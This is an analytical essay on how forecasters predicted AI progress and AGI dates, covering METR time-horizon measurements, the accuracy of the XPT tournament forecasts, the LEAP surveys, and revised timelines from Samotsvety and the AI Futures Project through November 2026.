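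METR's update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new tests of AI and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But on designing tests, the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". So models were improving at this work too, though from a low level and at a rate that nobody could measure well.

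Figures from inside the companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time when they had to write the software that runs finished models.

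A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of perhaps three hours on real research work, about a ninth of METR's figure. The gap is much wider for anyone who needs reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave the best models 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate of about nine minutes for Google.

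Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the problem. When Naam compared benchmark estimates for the models the two companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Critics also said that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be further ahead. But even a ratio of ten would mean a benchmark score is a poor guide to what an employee can safely delegate to a model. Team 343 had predicted something like this from its comparison with driverless cars.

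The most direct evidence for an early AGI is also the hardest to check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reported its estimate as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot reproduce the finding. Forecasters can give it some weight because METR saw the data, but it falls well short of the standard ImageNet and CASP met.

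#### From task length to AGI

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matters most for dates. Suppose that AGI would need a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work:

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (checkable tasks) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 3 hours (real research work) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2029 |
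| 3 hours (real research work) | 12 months | Spring 2036 |

Starting from the lower figure delays the date by only a year if performance on real work improves as fast as benchmark performance. If it improves more slowly, the delay could be much longer. The 12-month doubling time is only an illustration, though Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

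The threshold is also a guess. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks, so a team of agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might keep a project of any size moving. She doubts this would fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it, and that alone may take two months. On the other hand, a system that could do a year of programming would still not meet a strict definition of AGI, because in many office occupations nobody can check the answer by running a program.

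So the date depends heavily on how fast AI is improving at work that is difficult to check, which is also the work with the least data. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

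## Measuring what the choice did to forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Nobody has directly tested how much of this error came from comparing AI with past disappointments.

### How the 2022 forecasts scored

Three questions asked how well the best AI system would do on a benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Another question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

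| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Researchers can estimate such percentages from a forecaster's wider distribution. On several XPT questions about quantities, forecasters gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Suppose a forecaster's five numbers for a benchmark score are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 85. If the best system then scores 80, that is two-thirds of the way from 70 (the 75th percentile) to 85 (the 95th), which puts it at about the 88th percentile. The forecaster therefore gave about a 12% chance to a score of 80 or more.

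The answer changes slightly if the researcher joins the points with a curve instead of straight lines. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), David Atkinson fitted a curve to each forecaster's answers about AGI, combined the curves and got a 28% chance by 2030, compared with an average of 31% from the forecasters' direct answers. The shape of the curve matters more for extreme results, so the 2.3% for the Olympiad is less exact than it looks.

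If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of results will be higher than their median forecasts, and percentages like those in the table will average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were well below 50%. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But language models' rapid improvement at reasoning contributed to all four, so the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four. The experts thought that surprise was two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

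#### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and renewable energy. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters who expected little change usually scored well. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still did not beat the trend rule.

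The climate technology results are the most useful for judging the role of past hype. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. If the superforecasters had a general rule of distrusting promised technologies, they did not apply it strictly here.

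The generalist forecasters expected less progress than the experts on both climate technology and AI. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain both sets of forecasts without any argument about AI's history.

### Other explanations for the miss

Comparing the superforecasters' errors with the experts' gives a rough idea of how much the argument from past hype could explain. The superforecasters' average was about 40 percentage points below the 50% expected from good calibration, and the experts' was about 25 points below. If the experts did not rely on past hype, something else caused their shortfall, and it probably affected the superforecasters too. That leaves about 15 points, a little over a third of the superforecasters' shortfall, to be explained by differences between the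 two groups, and reliance on past hype is only one possible difference.

The calculation depends on the experts not having relied on the same argument, and some of them may have. People who work in AI know about its earlier disappointments, and nobody asked the participants how much weight they gave that history.

Doubts about scaling could plausibly explain both groups' forecasts. Team 342 wrote that some experts saw "fundamental limitations" in deep learning that more computing power could not overcome. Someone who believed that would have expected slow progress on MATH even without considering past technology hype.

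Both groups also greatly underestimated how much companies would spend on computing. The median superforecaster thought that the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and the median expert said $60 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million. In a separate analysis of the XPT, Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied spending growth of 6% to 11% a year, and that the experts' forecasts implied 6% to 20%. Researchers at Epoch, extrapolating past trends, used 34% to 91%.

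The teams had reasons for these low numbers. Team 337 thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Team 336 noted cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and expected a shortage of text to keep models small. Team 340 suggested that the recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

Team 340's suggestion is a claim about hype, so the explanations overlap. A forecaster who thinks AI is oversold will expect investors to lose interest, and will therefore forecast smaller models and lower scores. In that case, the argument from past hype affects the AI forecast partly by lowering the spending forecast, and a researcher who treated low spending as a separate cause would underestimate the argument's influence.

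Some teams used base rates unrelated to broken promises. Team 337 also took an outside view, but its reference class was fast trends. It observed that improvement as fast as the 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image recognition is hard to sustain and usually slows towards the average, although it admitted that the technology was still young. Team 339 considered the same question and concluded that "base rate thinking does not help much".

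Lack of knowledge about AI probably mattered too. It would explain why the AI experts did better, and it fits Peter McCluskey's account of superforecasters who never looked closely at the technology. But expertise only partly kept people from underestimating progress, even after several years of surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about a set of hard programming problems from the institute's LEAP survey in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

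That miss is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a gain of a few problems is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving in general.

Even people who expected AGI very soon have underestimated some results. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error. Past hype can hardly explain the rest, since it had not led these forecasters to think AGI was far off.

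Question wording is a poor explanation for the errors on benchmarks, because a test score leaves little room for interpretation, but it matters much more for AGI. The superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030 was a forecast of Nick Bostrom's public judgement as well as of the technology. The AI experts' 9% came from only five people.

Social pressure may also have affected the dates. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' central dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on long-range questions, so a superforecaster who privately expected AGI early had a reason to move towards the group. The superforecasters may also have converged because they heard good arguments. Only nine AI experts answered this question, so one or two of them changing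 their minds could have produced much of the increase in their spread.

None of this shows who was right about AGI. In the XPT, short-term accuracy was unrelated to what participants believed about long-term risks. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected them later. A forecaster who mispredicts next year's test scores can still be right about the next 30 years, particularly if the tests measure the easier part of the problem.

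### What an experiment could settle

To measure the effect of a reference class, researchers would have to assign it to forecasters at random. They could give one group a history of failed AI predictions, another a history of technologies that came earlier than predicted, such as solar power and computer Go, and a control group neither. If all the groups then answered the same forecasting questions, any difference between their answers larger than chance would produce would be an effect of the history they had read.

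Nobody has run this experiment for AI timelines. It would need more forecasters than the XPT had. With 80 superforecasters split into two equal groups, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, but would probably miss a smaller one.

Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the argument from past hype lowered anyone's forecast. Someone who already doubted AI may have mentioned Kurzweil because his record supported a view they held for other reasons. If so, persuading them that Kurzweil was irrelevant would have changed their rationale but not their forecast. Team 341's account of its own disagreement is evidence that past hype influenced some forecasters, though people can be wrong about why they believe something.

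The 2023 adversarial collaboration does not show how the choice of history affected forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute did not assign its participants different histories. Ezra Karger's survey shows that comparisons can change answers, since seeing a list of unlikely events drastically lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities than the public does, and a list of small numbers influences estimates more strongly than a history of technology.

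### Samotsvety's earlier dates

The forecasting group Samotsvety is a natural comparison, since its members were also generalists with good records. Samotsvety (2023) published individual forecasts from eight of them, who gave AGI a 20% to 40% chance of arriving by 2030, with an average of 31%. The lowest forecast was 20 times the XPT superforecasters' 1%.

The two questions differed because Samotsvety defined AGI by a demanding Turing test. The group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases. A commenter objected that a machine might transform the economy long before it could pass such a test, or pass it and have little economic effect. Samotsvety also made its forecasts almost three months after the XPT closed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

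An earlier forecast shows that ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. If the yearly chance stayed the same, that implies about 15% by the end of 2030, half the later figure but still far above 1%.

Mostly the same people took part in both rounds, so their explanation of the change is informative. They had spent more time on the subject and had used the latest AI systems. Some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and to semi-informative priors like Davidson's. But the group as a whole had moved towards "more direct considerations", such as how AI might progress each year and whether a war over Taiwan would interrupt it. These generalists now relied less on the outside view and more on the inside view, and their probabilities rose.

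This is the closest thing in the record to a test of what happens when forecasters rely less on history. It is a weak test because other things changed at the same time, and the new systems could have raised the forecasts even if the group had kept its old method. Samotsvety also warned that members who found AI interesting might have been more likely to take part, and that its good track record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year.

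The Samotsvety member with the latest date gave AGI a 50% chance by 2060, which was also the XPT superforecasters' median year for advanced AI. But this member gave a 23% chance by 2030, while the superforecasters' range implied only about 5% before 2035. Forecasters can therefore share a median date and still disagree sharply about the next decade. The argument from past hype would produce this pattern because it is specifically an argument against early dates. Believing that current methods might be enough, while allowing a large chance that they fail, would also produce it.

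### Dates implied by the forecasters' own inputs

Another comparison uses the same XPT participants, who forecast both when AGI would arrive and things that would affect the date, such as spending on computing. Hadshar put the latter forecasts into two models of AI timelines, and both produced earlier dates than the participants did.

Both models calculate how much computing power developers could effectively use in a given year:

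effective computing power = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The models then compare this with the amount that transformative AI might need. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates the requirement from comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes. The Direct Approach model, which Epoch released in May 2023, estimates it from scaling laws. Hadshar replaced some of each model's inputs with XPT forecasts but kept the model's estimate of the requirement.

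| How the superforecasters' figure was obtained | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Direct answer: world growth above 15% in a year | 3.8% |
| Direct answer: AGI | 13% |
| Cotra's model with their inputs | About 35% |
| Epoch's model with their inputs | 53% |

With these inputs, the median date for transformative AI was about 2080 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch's. With the experts' inputs, the median in Epoch's model was 2052, and the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 65%. By comparison, the experts gave a 16% chance when asked directly about growth above 15%.

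Epoch's own inputs gave a median of 2036, so the superforecasters' lower forecasts delayed the date by 29 years. Growth in spending made the biggest difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms. Leaving aside cheaper chips, the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective computing power shows why:

| | Superforecasters | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 6% to 11% | 34% to 91% |
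| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Years for a thousandfold increase | 12 to 26 | 3 to 9 |

A forecaster could thus reach a late date by making modest assumptions about money and algorithms, without distrusting anyone's promises. But the inputs explain only part of the result. Epoch's own inputs gave a 76% chance by 2070, and the superforecasters' inputs lowered it to 53%. When asked directly about AGI, the superforecasters gave a probability 40 points lower still.

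Those 40 points must come from something outside the inputs. The superforecasters may have doubted that any amount of computing power would be enough with current methods. They may also have had a more demanding outcome in mind, because the survey question was about AI that could fully replace human labour, while Epoch's model predicts when AI will match people at a task important enough to transform the economy. Or they may have applied the argument from past hype, reasoning that predictions of revolutionary change usually fail and lowering the result accordingly. The data cannot separate this last explanation from the others.

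The comparison shows that a forecaster who accepted either model would have needed a further reason to give AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. It does not show that the direct answers were wrong. Hadshar stresses that the calculated dates are not the forecasters' overall views, since they had not endorsed either model. Hadshar also used awkward substitutes for some inputs, such as a question about the efficiency of image recognition to estimate progress in algorithms generally.

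### What changed between 2022 and 2026

A single tournament cannot show how forecasters respond to new evidence, so the institute designed LEAP to question the same people roughly every month for three years. The panel included the 339 experts whom Murphy and colleagues describe, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In its first round, in the summer of 2025, the survey asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and compared the answers of people who took part both times:

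| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' average level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Experts' average level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Public's average level | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Superforecasters' most common choice | Technology of the decade (38%) | Technology of the century (43%) |

The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', and the gap between the two groups halved. But the change in the most common choice makes the shift look bigger than it was. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale also measures importance, so someone could raise their rating because they expected wider use of AI, without changing their AGI date.

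The 2026 survey's AGI dates, 2047 for the median superforecaster and 2050 for the median expert, are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The superforecasters therefore gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047 (50% of 80%). The experts' overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

This is still a large increase since the XPT, whose superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. An easier question is unlikely to explain it, because the LEAP definition was strict and required most panelists to agree that AGI existed. But some of the superforecasters may have been different people.

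By 2026 the superforecasters were no longer clearly the more skeptical group. Their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts'. On METR's time horizon measure, their median date for a model that could complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In the late-2025 survey the experts had still tended to predict more progress where the groups disagreed, so the change was either recent or limited to certain questions.

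Both groups continued to underestimate short-term progress. In the spring survey, the median superforecaster expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In an earlier round, the experts had given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI agents solved one in September 2026.

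#### Reasons the panelists gave

Some panelists still reasoned about hype, but mainly about hype in investment. In the late-2025 survey, several attributed high share prices and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, which they could believe without denying that the models worked. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff.

Superforecasters had the advantage of knowing the subject of another survey question, which asked when AI would beat a group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the superforecasters' early date shows less confidence in AI than it seems to. Many of the test's questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where computers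 have an advantage, and developers could enter many systems until one got lucky. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but these reasons came from the panelists themselves and are specific enough to check.

AI then did better than the forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters but not surpassed them. The comparison relied on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, which the institute adjusted statistically for newer questions. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for that autumn.

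In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the experienced forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) explained why he had changed his mind about language models. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had doubted that they could produce new insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he dropped that objection when they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He now thought they were close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his doubt was about a particular ability, and he dropped it when evidence of that ability appeared. A forecaster whose doubt rested on the failures of the 1960s would have had no equally obvious point at which to give it up.

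The next two rounds of LEAP did not produce new AGI dates, so the dates of 2047 and 2050 come from before most of the year's mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the first of these rounds, a survey from May and June 2026 in which superforecasters again resembled the experts. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the second round, which was about AI's possible benefits.

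### The gap in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expected much faster progress. Its members regularly publish revised forecasts, which makes them a useful comparison for LEAP. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published less than three weeks before the spring LEAP survey, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

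In November the group shortened its timelines again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By comparison, the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

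Different definitions explain some of the gap. LEAP's conditions on cost and on recognition by the panel might put its date a few years after a laboratory builds the system, but probably not two decades. LEAP's forecasts also allow for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, while the AI Futures Project excluded a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The dates of the surveys also matter, because the biggest influence on the November update was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which the LEAP panelists could not have known in May. Some of them would surely have shortened their timelines if they had seen it. But the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which is wide enough that a panelist who was cautious in May could reasonably have given it limited weight.

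The AI Futures Project had also been surprised. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up its own progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. People who expect very early dates can therefore make the same kind of error as the XPT superforecasters made on MATH, although the 1.7 figure is itself an estimate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

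They supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations, which put the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is less impressive because several of them relied on evidence from the same company, including its staff's own reports of how much AI helped them. If the staff were too optimistic, more than one of the dates would be too early.

Samotsvety is not an entirely independent source either. It thanked Eli Lifland, the update's lead author, among others, for contributing to its 2023 forecast. Generalists who predicted early AGI often knew one another and read the same reports, just as the XPT superforecasters discussed AI mainly with other participants.

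The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. A yes would therefore favor the experts' forecast nine to one, while a no would barely distinguish the two groups.
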